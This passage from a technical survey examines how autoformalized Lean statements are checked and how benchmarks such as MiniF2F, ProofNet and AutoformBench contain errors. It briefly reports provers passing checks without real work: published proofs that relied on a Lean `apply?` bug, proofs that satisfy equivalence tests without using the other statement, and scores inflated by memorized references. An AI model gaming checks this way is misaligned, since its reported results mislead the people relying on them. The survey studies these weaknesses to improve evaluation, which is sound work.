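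### Back-translation

Back-translation turns the formal statement back into English and compares the result with the original English statement. Language models are better at translating out of Lean than into it.

Lean Workbook, a collection of competition problems released in 2024, applied the method on a large scale. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers took problems from a web forum for competition mathematics and translated them with a model they had trained. Lean compiled the outputs, a model translated the successful ones back into English for comparison with the original problems, and people examined some of the results. Huang and colleagues report 25,200 finished pairs, while Poiroux and colleagues report about 57,000. *FMC* (2025) describes a similar pipeline that also uses feedback from the compiler and the comparison to repair translations in a loop.

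For example, the statement `root_two` from the previous section omits the word "positive". Its literal back-translation is "If $x$ is an integer and $x^2 = 4$, then $x = 2$", and comparing this with the source reveals the missing word.

The back-translator may silently correct an error in the formal statement. Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem allows zero, but a model that recognizes the theorem may write the familiar sentence about positive integers instead of what the code states. The back-translation then matches the original sentence, and the comparison misses the error. The name `FermatClaim` makes this more likely. Hiding the name and prompting for a literal rendering should help.

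Neither precaution helps when every natural English wording hides the error. Without the hypothesis that the set is nonempty, the formal extreme value theorem is false, but its literal back-translation, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", matches the source sentence word for word. The matrix theorem from the second section is back-translated as a claim about sets "closed under products and inverses". Its formal statement is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, a convention that doesn't appear in the English.

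Yu and colleagues tested back-translation on formalizations of Chinese exam problems that people had labeled as correct or incorrect. Its precision was 93%, but its recall was 50%. They ran the procedure four times and accepted a statement only if all four runs agreed, so a silent correction could get an incorrect statement accepted only if it happened in every run. The same rule explains some of the low recall. If each run independently accepted a correct statement 84% of the time, all four would accept it about half the time. Under the same four-run rule, a language model that compared the Lean code directly with the source accepted every correct statement, but its precision was 73%.

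*SemantEq* cites an audit by Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025) that found a large disagreement between a back-translation judge and manual review on MiniF2F.

### Proving two statements equivalent

If a trusted formal version of the source already exists, Lean can help with the comparison. Suppose that a person has written `reference` and a model has written `candidate`:

```lean
theorem reference (x : ℤ) (hpos : 0 < x) (hsq : x ^ 2 = 4) : x = 2 := by
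  sorry

theorem candidate (y : ℤ) (h : y * y = 4 ∧ y > 0) : y = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The two differ in the name of the variable, the order of the conditions and the way they write the square. To show that they are equivalent, one proves each from the other:

```lean
example (y : ℤ) (h : y * y = 4 ∧ y > 0) : y = 2 := by
  exact reference y h.2 (by rw [pow_two]; exact h.1)

example (x : ℤ) (hpos : 0 < x) (hsq : x ^ 2 = 4) : x = 2 := by
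  exact candidate x ⟨by rw [← pow_two]; exact hsq, hpos⟩
```

The first proof applies `reference` to $y$. This requires proofs that $y$ is positive, which is the second half of `h`, and that $y^2 = 4$, which is the first half after rewriting the square as a product. The second proof does the same in the other direction. `reference` and `candidate` can both end in `sorry` because the check only tests whether each statement follows from the other.

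If the candidate omitted `y > 0`, it would still imply the reference, but the reference would not imply the candidate, because the candidate is false for $y = -2$. So a proof in only one direction also shows which statement is at least as strong.

BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence) automates this test. For each direction, it first runs `exact?`, a Lean tactic that searches for a known fact to finish the proof in one step. If that fails, a language model tries to write a proof using only eleven permitted tactics. The proof must mention the other statement by name.

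BEq+, which Poiroux and colleagues developed, replaces the language model with a fixed procedure that runs on an ordinary processor. In each direction it tries up to three strategies:

1. It runs `exact?` but allows it to use only the other statement.
2. It matches the conclusion of the other statement with the goal, then uses standard tactics to derive the hypotheses that the other statement needs.
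3. It first proves the conclusion of the other statement as an intermediate fact, then tries to reach the goal from there.

BEq and BEq+ each had high precision but low recall when tested. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), which proposes a rival measure, tested BEq on translations of two benchmarks. Poiroux and colleagues tested BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, their set of 3,752 human-labeled translations.

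| Test | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq | MiniF2F translations | 98.3% | 46.7% |
| BEq | ProofNet translations | 100% | 16.3% |
| BEq+ | ProofNetVerif | 98.0% | 48.3% |

The perfect precision on ProofNet rests on only eight accepted translations.

### What a failed equivalence proof means

Because recall is so low, a failure to find both proofs is almost no evidence that a translation is wrong. The search tries a few strategies for a limited time, and two faithful versions of a theorem may differ by a fact that is hard to prove. A longer search can't remove the problem entirely, because no program can decide every case.

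Zhang and colleagues, for example, used BEq to compare each of 40 expert-confirmed translations with other accepted translations of the same statement. BEq proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent, including all 46 with essentially the same code but only 67 of the 137 whose code differed. The judges had accepted every translation in the remaining 70 pairs, so most of these are probably equivalent too.

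Low recall does less harm when comparing translators, because it lowers every score. Across 65 combinations of model and method, Poiroux and colleagues found that the accuracy reported by human raters had a correlation of 0.97 with the BEq+ score, but only 0.66 with the compile rate.

The test also needs the reference statement, because Lean can't use the English source. BEq can therefore evaluate translators on texts that someone has already formalized, but it is nearly useless for checking the translation of a new text. If the reference contains a mistake, a candidate that repeats it passes.

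### Proofs that ignore the other statement

Since any two true statements imply each other, a strong prover could get two unrelated theorems accepted as equivalent by proving each from scratch. Requiring each proof to name the other statement is meant to prevent this, but a proof can name a statement without relying on it.

*SemantEq* measures the effect with 100 pairs of statements that are not equivalent, half of them constructed for the test. BEq+ accepted 54 of the pairs as equivalent. These included all 18 pairs in which one statement contained an extra claim that was easy to prove, and 13 of the 14 that paired a statement with an unrelated true fact. The set includes every pair that BEq+ was known to have wrongly accepted in the ProofNetVerif test, so these figures are not an estimate of how often it errs in practice.

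A better prover makes the problem worse. When asked for any valid proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol proved both directions for 43 to 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, depending on the prompt.

*SemantEq* therefore accepts a proof only if it turns each statement into the other through a chain of permitted steps. These steps are rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or "if and only if" theorem from Mathlib, changing variables, and weakening the statement, for example by dropping part of a conclusion. A program identifies the steps by inspecting the finished proof in Lean's core language. The program certified 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 non-equivalent ones, using proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote under the most successful of four prompts.

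*SemantEq* also provides a search that uses no language model. On 1,303 test pairs from ProofNetVerif, it had 100% precision and 65.6% recall, compared with 95.8% and 61.8% for BEq+. These figures reflect a review that changed 102 labels from "equivalent" to "not equivalent". Of those 102 pairs, 88 were reviewed partly because the new search had not accepted them, so the corrections partly favor its recall. Its lead over BEq+ was similar under the original labels, at 2.6 points.

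Equivalence is partly a matter of definition. The labels in ProofNetVerif record whether a candidate is faithful to the English source, while *SemantEq* tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) uses a third criterion, whether the same English statement could faithfully describe both the candidate and the reference.

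### LeanScorer

A language-model judge needs no reference because it compares the source with the Lean code directly. A judge asked for a single verdict can easily overlook one missing condition in a long statement, so LeanScorer, which Yu and colleagues built to evaluate *Mathesis*, splits the task into smaller parts.

One call to a language model divides the source into its conditions and conclusions. A second call compares each part with the Lean code and labels it a match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. Anything that appears only in the source or only in the code also counts against the translation. The labels have the values 1, 0.5 and 0, and a formula called the Sugeno integral combines them. With the $n$ values sorted as $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_n$, the score is

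$$S = \max_{1 \le i \le n}\ \min\bigl(v_i,\ \mu(s_i)\bigr),$$

where $s_i$ contains the parts from number $i$ to number $n$. The weight $\mu(s)$ is 0 if $s$ contains a major inconsistency. Otherwise it is the share of all parts that $s$ contains, multiplied by $1 - \delta h$, where $h$ is the number of minor inconsistencies in $s$. The deduction $\delta$ is 0.1 if $h$ is at most 1 and 0.2 if it is larger, and negative weights count as 0.

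The paper works through the problem of showing that $1/a_1 + \dots + 1/a_n < 3/2$ for the sequence with $a_1 = 1$ and $a_{k+1} = 3a_k + 1$. The Lean version numbers the terms of the sum from 0, which the judge marks as a minor inconsistency, although the sum is the same. The other three parts match, so the values are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. Taking all four parts gives $\min(0.5, 0.9) = 0.5$, and taking the three matches gives $\min(1, 0.75) = 0.75$. The score is the larger of the two, 0.75, which is above the passing mark of 0.6. With two minor inconsistencies among four parts, the score would be 0.5 and the translation would fail.

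Yu and colleagues write that any major inconsistency is strictly penalized, but their formula, taken literally, doesn't do this. One major inconsistency and three matches also give 0.75, because the three matches alone have a weight of 0.75. The program presumably treats this case separately.

On the labeled exam problems, LeanScorer had 94% precision and 89% recall, a better balance than either back-translation or a single verdict.

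### Trained critics

Another approach is to train a model to judge translations. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *CriticLean* with supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning. Their critics distinguished correct from incorrect formalizations better than strong general models did on CriticLeanBench, a test the researchers built for this purpose. The team also used its framework to build FineLeanCorpus, a collection of more than 509,000 problems with Lean versions, from which Shebzukhov later drew training data.

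A trained critic is limited by its training examples. Yu and colleagues warn that such models may do worse on kinds of mathematics missing from their training data, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that judges trained on older models' outputs become less accurate when judging newer models' outputs.

### When an imperfect judge joins a repair loop

A judge's mistakes have further effects inside a repair loop, because each rejection triggers a revision. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) analyze these effects mathematically in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*. They call each check a proxy because it stands in for a full comparison of meaning. A check's error rates are $f$, the share of correct outputs it rejects, and $m$, the share of incorrect outputs it accepts.

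Consider a loop that returns the first version to pass all its checks. Let $c$ be the share of problems for which it returns a correct version and $w$ the share for which it returns a wrong one. If a new check joins the loop, and the sequence of versions stays the same, the new share of wrong results $w'$ satisfies

$$m\,w \le w' \le w + f c.$$

Suppose that $c$ is 60% and $w$ is 20%, and that the new judge has $f = 10\%$ and $m = 30\%$. Then $w'$ lies between 6% and 26%. In the best case, the judge lets through 6 of every 20 wrong results and the loop returns no other wrong ones. In the worst case, every result the judge rejects, including 6 of every 60 correct ones, is replaced by a wrong one that passes. A judge can therefore increase the number of wrong results, but only by rejecting correct ones.

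A second theorem shows that the share of problems that start with a correct draft and end with a wrong result is at most the share that start with a correct draft the checks reject. After such a false rejection, a harmful revision can survive if no judge checks the kind of change it makes, if the relevant judges miss the error, or if the loop ranks progress with the proof assistant above the judges' warnings.

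Xu and colleagues tested the theory with eight checks, four of them based on a language model. The data included ProofNet and MiniF2F, both in Lean, and e-SNLI, a set of short everyday inferences, in Isabelle. The table compares human annotation with two judges, one that assesses each statement inside the loop and one that grades the finished output.

| Data | Statement judge, $f$ | Statement judge, $m$ | Final judge, $f$ | Final judge, $m$ |
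|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 0.6% | 73.3% | 2.9% | 72.1% |
| MiniF2F | 5.3% | 9.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| e-SNLI | 6.8% | 24.7% | 16.4% | 39.2% |

The same statement judge missed about a tenth of the errors in school-level problems but nearly three quarters of those in undergraduate mathematics, so an error rate measured on one kind of text doesn't carry over to another.

The statement judge still helped. Without it, wrong results passed the remaining checks on 15.2% of ProofNet problems, up from 9.0%, and on 28.0% of e-SNLI problems, up from 10.7%. These shares depend on the final judge. On ProofNet, that judge missed most errors and ran on the same model that wrote the translations, so the true shares there are probably higher.

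Human annotators judged that the loop fixed 8% of ProofNet problems and 16% of MiniF2F problems and damaged none. On e-SNLI it fixed 16% but damaged 8%. This fits the second theorem, since 24% of the annotated e-SNLI problems began with a correct draft that a check had rejected. In a separate measurement, the researchers traced five cases in the Lean data where a revision changed the meaning for the worse. The loop kept three of these revisions because they improved Lean's verdict, two of them despite a judge's warning.

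### Comparing judges with human reviewers

Zhang and colleagues tested their rule that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro must accept a translation by running Aristotle on 60 randomly chosen textbook statements. One output was missing, and three people, two of whom had co-written the paper, graded the other 59 without seeing the two models' verdicts. The researchers also ran LeanScorer on the same outputs.

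| | Two judges | LeanScorer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human majority | 54 of 59 (91.5%) | 45 of 59 (76.3%) |
| Accepted outputs that the majority also accepted | 44 of 46 | 36 of 39 |
| Rejected outputs that the majority also rejected | 10 of 13 | 9 of 20 |

When either method accepted an output, people nearly always agreed. But LeanScorer rejected 11 translations that people considered faithful, while the two judges rejected only three. LeanScorer ran on DeepSeek-V3, an older model, so the comparison doesn't show that its method is worse. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the two judges' agreement is 82% to 96%.

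The second judge adds limited protection. Across all the systems in the study, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted. Different language models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The human reviewers also disagreed with each other, with any two giving the same verdict on 76% to 91% of the outputs. Where two reviewers agreed, the two-judge rule matched their verdict 93% to 96% of the time, and the third reviewer matched it 80% to 98% of the time. By this measure, the rule is about as reliable as a third reviewer.

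Some of the disagreement has no clear resolution. One exercise asks for a proof that the map $x \mapsto (x, 1)$ from a group $G$ to $G \times H$ is an injective homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication and never sends two different elements to the same place. The Lean version includes only the claim that the map is injective, because in Mathlib the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Both judges gave it 10, and the reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6. In another case, Gemini gave only 5 to a translation about contractible spaces that every reviewer accepted.

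The human majority is not always right either. Lean later showed that it had accepted at least three unfaithful translations in the study.

### An older judge and newer translators

GPT-5.2 then graded translations by two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as the only judge because Gemini was unavailable. For each model, it accepted translations of 83% of the 227 statements, compared with 21% when it had translated them itself in one attempt without tools. It rejected 54 translations that compiled, 25 from GPT-6 Astra and 29 from Opus 5.5.

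Two newer models reviewed these rejections. Claude Opus 5.5 classified each one with the help of Lean, GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classification, and disagreements about translation errors went to a further round that GPT-6.1 Sol decided. They attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors, 32 to the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and 7 to either the judge or such defects. When the researchers tested this kind of review on earlier outputs, it missed about one in six of the errors that people had found. Correcting for that would raise the number of translation errors from four to about five. Opus 5.5 was also reviewing its own translations, though some of the judge's errors can be confirmed without trusting either reviewer.

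In 10 cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's translation and rejected an essentially identical one from the other model. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in 9 of these. In one case, both models literally translated a textbook statement that places the Hausdorff condition on the wrong space. GPT-5.2 gave one translation 10 and the other 4, objecting to the textbook's mistake only in the latter. In another case, it rejected a translation because it claimed that a product of two permutations gave the inverse of the intended one, but a direct computation in Lean showed that it did not.

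Grading each output five more times with GPT-5.2 still left 37 of the 50 mistaken or doubtful rejections in place. Giving the judge the relevant Mathlib definitions made almost no difference. Requiring a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to reject the output too still caught all four real errors, but it also kept 29 of the other rejections.

### Why rejections become less informative

A judge can produce mostly false alarms without having become any worse. Let $e$ be the share of a translator's compiling outputs that are unfaithful. As before, $f$ is the share of faithful outputs that the judge rejects and $m$ is the share of unfaithful outputs that it accepts. Among all compiling outputs, a share $e(1-m)$ are unfaithful and rejected, and a share $(1-e)f$ are faithful and rejected. The share of rejections that are real errors is therefore

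$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

The next table applies the same judge, with $f = m = 10\%$, to 1,000 compiling outputs from each of two translators:

| | $e = 30\%$ | $e = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful and rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Faithful but rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Unfaithful but accepted | 30 | 1 |
| Faithful and accepted | 630 | 891 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |

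Four out of five rejections are correct for the weaker translator, but for the stronger one the judge rejects 99 good translations and only 9 bad ones. Real errors make up less than half of the rejections once $e$ falls below $f/(1-m+f)$, which is 10% here.

A fixed judge also limits the score a translator can reach. With $f = 10\%$, even a perfect translator would appear wrong 10% of the time, and developers could mistake that for room to improve. The ranking of translators stays the same as long as $f$ and $m$ are the same for all of them, but the differences between the best ones become small. In this example, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% raises the accepted share only from 88.4% to 89.2%.

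The results for the newer models are consistent with this. GPT-5.2 rejected 11% to 12% of their compiling outputs for reasons other than a confirmed translation error, while the errors found among the rejections amount to 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling outputs and 1.4% of Opus 5.5's. These two error rates are lower bounds on $e$, because nobody reviewed the outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted from these models, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

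## Benchmarks for autoformalization and the errors in them

A faulty benchmark, like a fixed judge, can hide the difference between two good translators. About a third of the formal statements in one of the best-known test sets have errors. Benchmarks that look alike can also measure quite different abilities.

### What the benchmarks measure

The oldest benchmarks pair each English problem with a formal version that a person wrote. A translator succeeds if its output means the same thing as that version. MiniF2F, ProofNet and its corrected version ProofNet# work this way, and so does RLM25, which Poiroux and colleagues built from six projects that formalize recent research. Researchers also use the formal statements in MiniF2F and ProofNet alone to test provers, which succeed if the proof assistant accepts their proofs.

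Other benchmarks test the evaluator. Each item contains a finished translation with a human verdict, and a judge or an equivalence test succeeds if it reaches the same verdict. Examples include ProofNetVerif and ConsistencyCheck, as well as CriticLeanBench, which Peng and colleagues built to test their critics. *ASSESS* (2025) adds 1,247 pairs of formal statements, which experts labeled for both logical equivalence and similar structure.

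In a third group of benchmarks, the model receives the formal statement and has to prove it. *RLMEval* (2025) takes its theorems from research projects. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 fields of university mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses theorems that need long formal developments.

| Benchmark | Size | Source | Language | Formal statement | Success means |
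|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 488 | Competitions and textbooks | Lean, Isabelle and others | Human reference | Translation has the same meaning |
| ProofNet | 371 | Undergraduate textbooks | Lean | Human reference | Translation has the same meaning |
| ProofNet# | 371 | ProofNet | Lean | Corrected reference | Translation has the same meaning |
| RLM25 | 619 | Six research projects | Lean | Reference from the project | Translation has the same meaning |
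| ProofNetVerif | 3,752 | Model translations of ProofNet | Lean | Reference and a translation to judge | Verdict matches the human label |
| ConsistencyCheck | 859 | MiniF2F and ProofNet | Lean | Statement to judge | Verdict matches the expert label |
| RLMEval | 613 | Six research projects | Lean | Given to the model | Lean accepts the proof |
| MathAdv | 321 (298 in Lean) | Textbooks and experts | Lean | Given to the model | Lean accepts the proof |
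| AutoformBench | 341 | 24 advanced texts | Lean | Given to the model | Lean accepts every required proof |

### From input to score

An exercise in Walter Rudin's analysis textbook asks for a proof that every closed set in a separable metric space is the union of a perfect set and a set that is at most countable. A perfect set is closed and has no isolated points. Apart from names, this is the reference in ProofNet#:

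```lean
theorem closed_split (X : Type*) [MetricSpace X]
    [TopologicalSpace.SeparableSpace X] (A : Set X) (hA : IsClosed A) :
    ∃ P C : Set X, A = P ∪ C ∧ Perfect P ∧ C.Countable := by
  sorry
```

The translator sees only the English sentence. Output that Lean accepts counts toward the compile rate. Then either a person compares the output with the English or BEq+ tries to prove it equivalent to the reference, and the output scores 1 or 0.

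Each row of ProofNetVerif contains an English sentence, its reference formalization, one model's translation and a human label marking that translation correct or incorrect. An evaluator compares the translation with the English or the reference, and the labels are used to calculate the evaluator's precision and recall. Accuracy would be misleading because only 1,142 of the 3,752 translations are correct, so an evaluator that rejected every translation would be right 70% of the time.

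AutoformBench tasks take much longer. One is to prove Rouché's theorem, which says that if $|g| < |f|$ everywhere on a closed curve, then $f$ and $f+g$ have equally many zeros inside it. The agent receives a locked Lean file with the theorem and the definitions it uses, an editable copy, and the textbook's proof. It can edit files, run Lean and search Mathlib. When it finishes, the grader moves only the agent's proof files into a clean workspace, where `comparator` checks that the theorem is unchanged and a second, independently written kernel checks the proof again. The task counts as solved only if every required proof passes. Claude Opus 5 solved this task with the textbook. Without it, the model built the tools for counting zeros but stopped before connecting them to the number of times a curve winds around a point.

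### Compile rates beside stricter scores

On RLM25, Poiroux and colleagues report both the compile rate and the share of translations that BEq+ found equivalent to the reference:

| Model | Compiles | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B, trained on Lean Workbook | 23.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, 12 worked examples | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| Llemma-7B, 12 worked examples | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Llama3-8B, 12 worked examples | 2.8% | 0.4% |

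A compile-only score would rank the Lean Workbook model far above the same base model prompted with a few examples, even though the base model produced more than twice as many equivalent translations. BEq+ misses about half of the correct translations, so the true rates are probably higher, but the compile-only ranking would still be wrong.

Another reason all four rows are low is that the models saw a single sentence from a research project without the project's definitions. When the researchers added the preceding part of the Lean file, with its proofs removed, BEq+ accepted about 24% of the translations from both Llemma-7B and GPT-4o. The published version of the paper, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025), stresses this need for context.

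Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, measured how much a complete pipeline's score changes when the formal statements are checked for meaning. A translator formalized each English problem, Lean experts picked its first faithful output, and a prover tried to prove it. With Kimina-Autoformalizer and Goedel-Prover-V2, the pipeline proved 77.5% of the MiniF2F test problems. The score fell to 49.2% when the researchers gave no credit for proofs of greatly simplified problems. On their corrected version of MiniF2F, the same pipeline scored 74.2% without this check and 69.7% with it, so most of the original 28-point gap came from the benchmark.

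A language-model judge can be as misleading as a compile rate. When the translator Herald had 128 attempts per problem, an automated judge passed 97.5% of the MiniF2F test problems, while the experts accepted 62.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the experts saw only the first translation that compiled, and the judge apparently had up to 128 chances to accept one. When Kimina-Autoformalizer had a single attempt per problem, the judge was stricter than the experts, passing 58.6% of the translations while they accepted 88.1%.

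### AutoformBench

Arnal and colleagues at Meta released AutoformBench in November 2026. Most of its 24 sources are university course notes, and the topics range from elliptic curves to high-dimensional statistics. They looked for theorems that Mathlib doesn't contain but whose foundations it partly covers. Experts with at least a PhD wrote each target statement in Lean, along with the definitions it needs. A second expert reviewed the result, and so did the researchers, with help from AI models.

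The 341 tasks contain 1,155 missing proofs. Most tasks have only one, but the largest has 59. Nine models, released between May and September 2026, each had up to $200 per task:

| Model | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% |
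| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% |

Mostly the same tasks are hard for all nine models. All nine solved the same 129 tasks, and none solved 59 others. GPT-6 Astra failed only one task that any other model solved, and it alone solved 66.

Most of the work in Astra's accepted solutions is building theory. Of the code that the proofs depend on, 94% lies outside the required proofs, in supporting lemmas and definitions. The median solution uses 300 lines of new code, and 73% introduce new definitions.

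Success depended almost entirely on access to Lean. On the 230 tasks with one missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 as an agent but only 6 when it had to answer in a single reply without tools. In a test on 72 tasks, removing both ways of running Lean cut its successes from 43 or 44 to 4. The test software also rejected early reports of failure and told the model to continue, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 41 of its 179 tasks only after such a rejection.

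Access to the textbook mattered much less. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the source text and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without it. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the models' prior knowledge of mathematics. AutoformBench therefore mainly tests whether a model can prove a given Lean theorem and build what the proof needs. It does not test the translation of statements, and a model can do well without translating the source's argument.

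The audit also caught an error in one of the sources, a textbook by Francis Bach. The book gives the smallest value of a certain kind of set function $F$ as $F(V) - \min \lVert s\rVert_1$, where $V$ is the whole set and $s$ ranges over vectors determined by $F$, but the correct value is half of that. For example, if $V$ has one element, with $F(\emptyset) = 0$ and $F(V) = -1$, then the only vector is $s = -1$, and the printed formula gives $-2$ instead of $-1$. A literal translation would have made the task impossible, so the benchmark uses the corrected formula.

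### MathAdv

MathAdv, from August 2026, has 321 problems, mostly from textbooks, of which 298 are formalized in Lean. The other 23 were left out because Mathlib lacks the necessary concepts. A language model drafted each statement and revised it in response to compiler errors until it compiled. To check the meaning, a different language model and a human expert compared the statement with the source and returned any discrepancies to the translator. A second expert then reviewed the result.

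To decide what to leave to the compiler, Yuan and colleagues tested models on "junk theorems", which look like nonsense but compile because of Lean's default values. GPT-5.5 explained the trick in every one, but predicted that only 58% would compile. DeepSeek V4-Pro explained nearly all of them and predicted that 4% would compile. Because every example does compile, the test can't distinguish poor judgment from a tendency to answer "no". In either case, it is better to run Lean than to ask a model whether a statement compiles.

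The published proof scores are low. The best system in the main table, Goedel-Prover-V2, reached 21.9%, and GPT-5.4 without an agent reached 10.6%. These percentages fit a total of 320 problems rather than the 298 with Lean statements, so the true rates may be slightly higher. The scores are also weak evidence of what current agents can do. Using the coding agent Codex, GPT-5.4 proved 21 problems that it had failed to prove alone, and AutoformBench shows how large a difference an agent can make for newer models.

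### Errors in the reference statements

Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of the 488 Lean statements in MiniF2F. Sixteen of the originals had no proof. One assumes that $r^{1/3} + 1/r^{1/3} = 3$ and concludes that $r^3 + 1/r^3 = 5778$:

```lean
theorem cube_root_sum (r : ℝ)
    (h : r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) = 3) :
    r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778 := by
  sorry
```

This is correct for positive $r$. But for negative $r$, Mathlib's power function returns the real part of a complex cube root, which is $|r|^{1/3}/2$. So $r = -(72 + 32\sqrt5)$ satisfies the hypothesis, because $|r|^{1/3} = 3 + \sqrt5$, but $r^3 + 1/r^3$ is negative.

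Far more statements were too easy. The researchers classed 81 as excessively simplified and another 88 as simplified. In one problem, the task is to find $x$ given the infinite nested square root $\sqrt{x + \sqrt{x + \cdots}} = 9$. The conclusion of the old Lean version was only $9 = \sqrt{x + 9}$, without the last step, $x = 72$.

They released two corrected versions. One keeps the problems close to the old benchmark but makes the English and Lean statements match. The other restores the original competition problems, so a model may have to find the answer as well as prove it.

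Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 statements (31.8%) in existing Lean 4 versions of ProofNet and corrected them in ProofNet#. Chen and colleagues report that ConsistencyCheck's experts, who were stricter, found errors in 38.5% of ProofNet's human-written statements and 16.4% of MiniF2F's. The MiniF2F figure is much lower than the share that Ospanov and colleagues corrected, probably because they also changed statements to match the original competition more closely.

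The best language-model judge agreed with the ConsistencyCheck experts 85.8% of the time, but a judge that accepted every statement might score 74%. That estimate assumes the set consists of exactly the statements in MiniF2F and ProofNet, which also total 859. About 223 of them would then be faulty.

Automatic checks catch few of these errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes programs that search Lean statements for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and risky arithmetic. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, the programs raised 4,833 warnings and certified 398 faults, half of them axioms or missing proofs in ProverBench. In the original ProofNet, they certified only five faults, while people found 118.

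The programs also certified one fault in ProofNet# and eight in each corrected version of MiniF2F, including three counterexamples. Ospanov and colleagues say they have a Lean proof of every corrected statement, and a statement with a proof can't have a counterexample. The two groups may have examined different releases.

The English problem statement can also be wrong. In the ProverBench problem about $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$, whose Lean version never defines $u$, the source text has two variables swapped. With $u = y - 2x$, the equation becomes $u^2 - 3x^2 = 1$, so the formula should start with $u + x\sqrt3$, not $x + u\sqrt3$. Adding the missing definition of $u$ would therefore leave the theorem false.

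### How a faulty statement changes the score

False statements in a benchmark lower provers' scores, and oversimplified ones raise them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* corrected 20 statements with certified faults. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 42 of the 45 oversimplified statements in the MiniF2F test set, but only 36 after Ospanov and colleagues restored their difficulty. An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, fell from 21 to 10. Over the whole test set, Goedel-Prover-V2's score dropped from 82.0% to 74.2%.

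The effect of wrong references on a translator's score depends on the scoring method. A person who compares the output with the English can ignore a wrong reference, but an equivalence test will fail a faithful translation if the reference is wrong. If 118 of 371 references are wrong, a translator that is always faithful can match at most 68.2% of them, while a model that has memorized the references could score 100%.

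Rudin's exercise shows how such a reversal can happen. When ProofNet appeared, Mathlib had no `Perfect`, so the reference described a perfect set as closed and equal to its set of cluster points. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* treats that description as equivalent to the usual definition in ordinary mathematics, but Mathlib's `ClusterPt` counts every point of a set as a cluster point, even an isolated one. The reference's condition therefore means only that the set is closed, and the theorem can be proved trivially by taking $P = A$ and $C$ empty. A faithful translation fails an equivalence test against that reference, while one that repeats the mistake passes.

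A scoring program can also count a theorem as proved when it has no proof. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the tactic `apply?` appear to succeed without producing a kernel-checked theorem. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, one of them for a MiniF2F problem.

Different groups have repaired and updated MiniF2F separately, and papers often do not say which version they used. A difference of a few points between two papers' scores may therefore come from differences between the versions.

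### Statements seen in training

MiniF2F and ProofNet have been online for years, so a model's training data may include both the problems and the reference statements. Some developers also train on them deliberately. The Lean Workbook team did, so Poiroux and colleagues used only RLM25 to test models trained on Lean Workbook data.

RLM25 tried to avoid the problem by using six projects that first appeared between October 2023 and March 2024, because GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. This doesn't work for newer models, whose training data could include those projects.

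Ospanov and colleagues found a possible sign of contamination. On the test half of MiniF2F, experts accepted 88.1% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's translations of the old problems but only 79.5% of its translations of the corrected ones. Herald also did worse on the corrected problems, while the general model o4-mini improved from 46.3% to 51.6%. If the specialized models had memorized the old statements, this would help them less once the wording changed. But the new English texts are often longer and more precise, which could help a general reasoning model and hurt small specialized ones even if none of them had memorized the old problems.

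A low score on unfamiliar material doesn't prove contamination. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu et al., 2025) compared translators on ProofNet and on Con-NF, a set drawn from a different kind of mathematics than the training data. With eight attempts, the strongest earlier method scored 12.8% on ProofNet and 4.6% on Con-NF. The paper's own system, which looks up relevant library definitions before it translates, scored 18.2% and 16.9%. Much of the earlier method's drop on Con-NF apparently came from missing definitions.

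MathAdv tests memorization by rewording 30 problems. One original asks for a proof that all weighted averages of three given points form a certain triangle. The new version asks for a proof that the points' convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them, is that triangle. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six originals whose reworded versions it failed, and it never solved a reworded version after failing the original. Most other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Memorization could explain this, but the rewording could also have made the problems harder, since in this example it adds a step by introducing the convex hull.

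### Which sets still separate models

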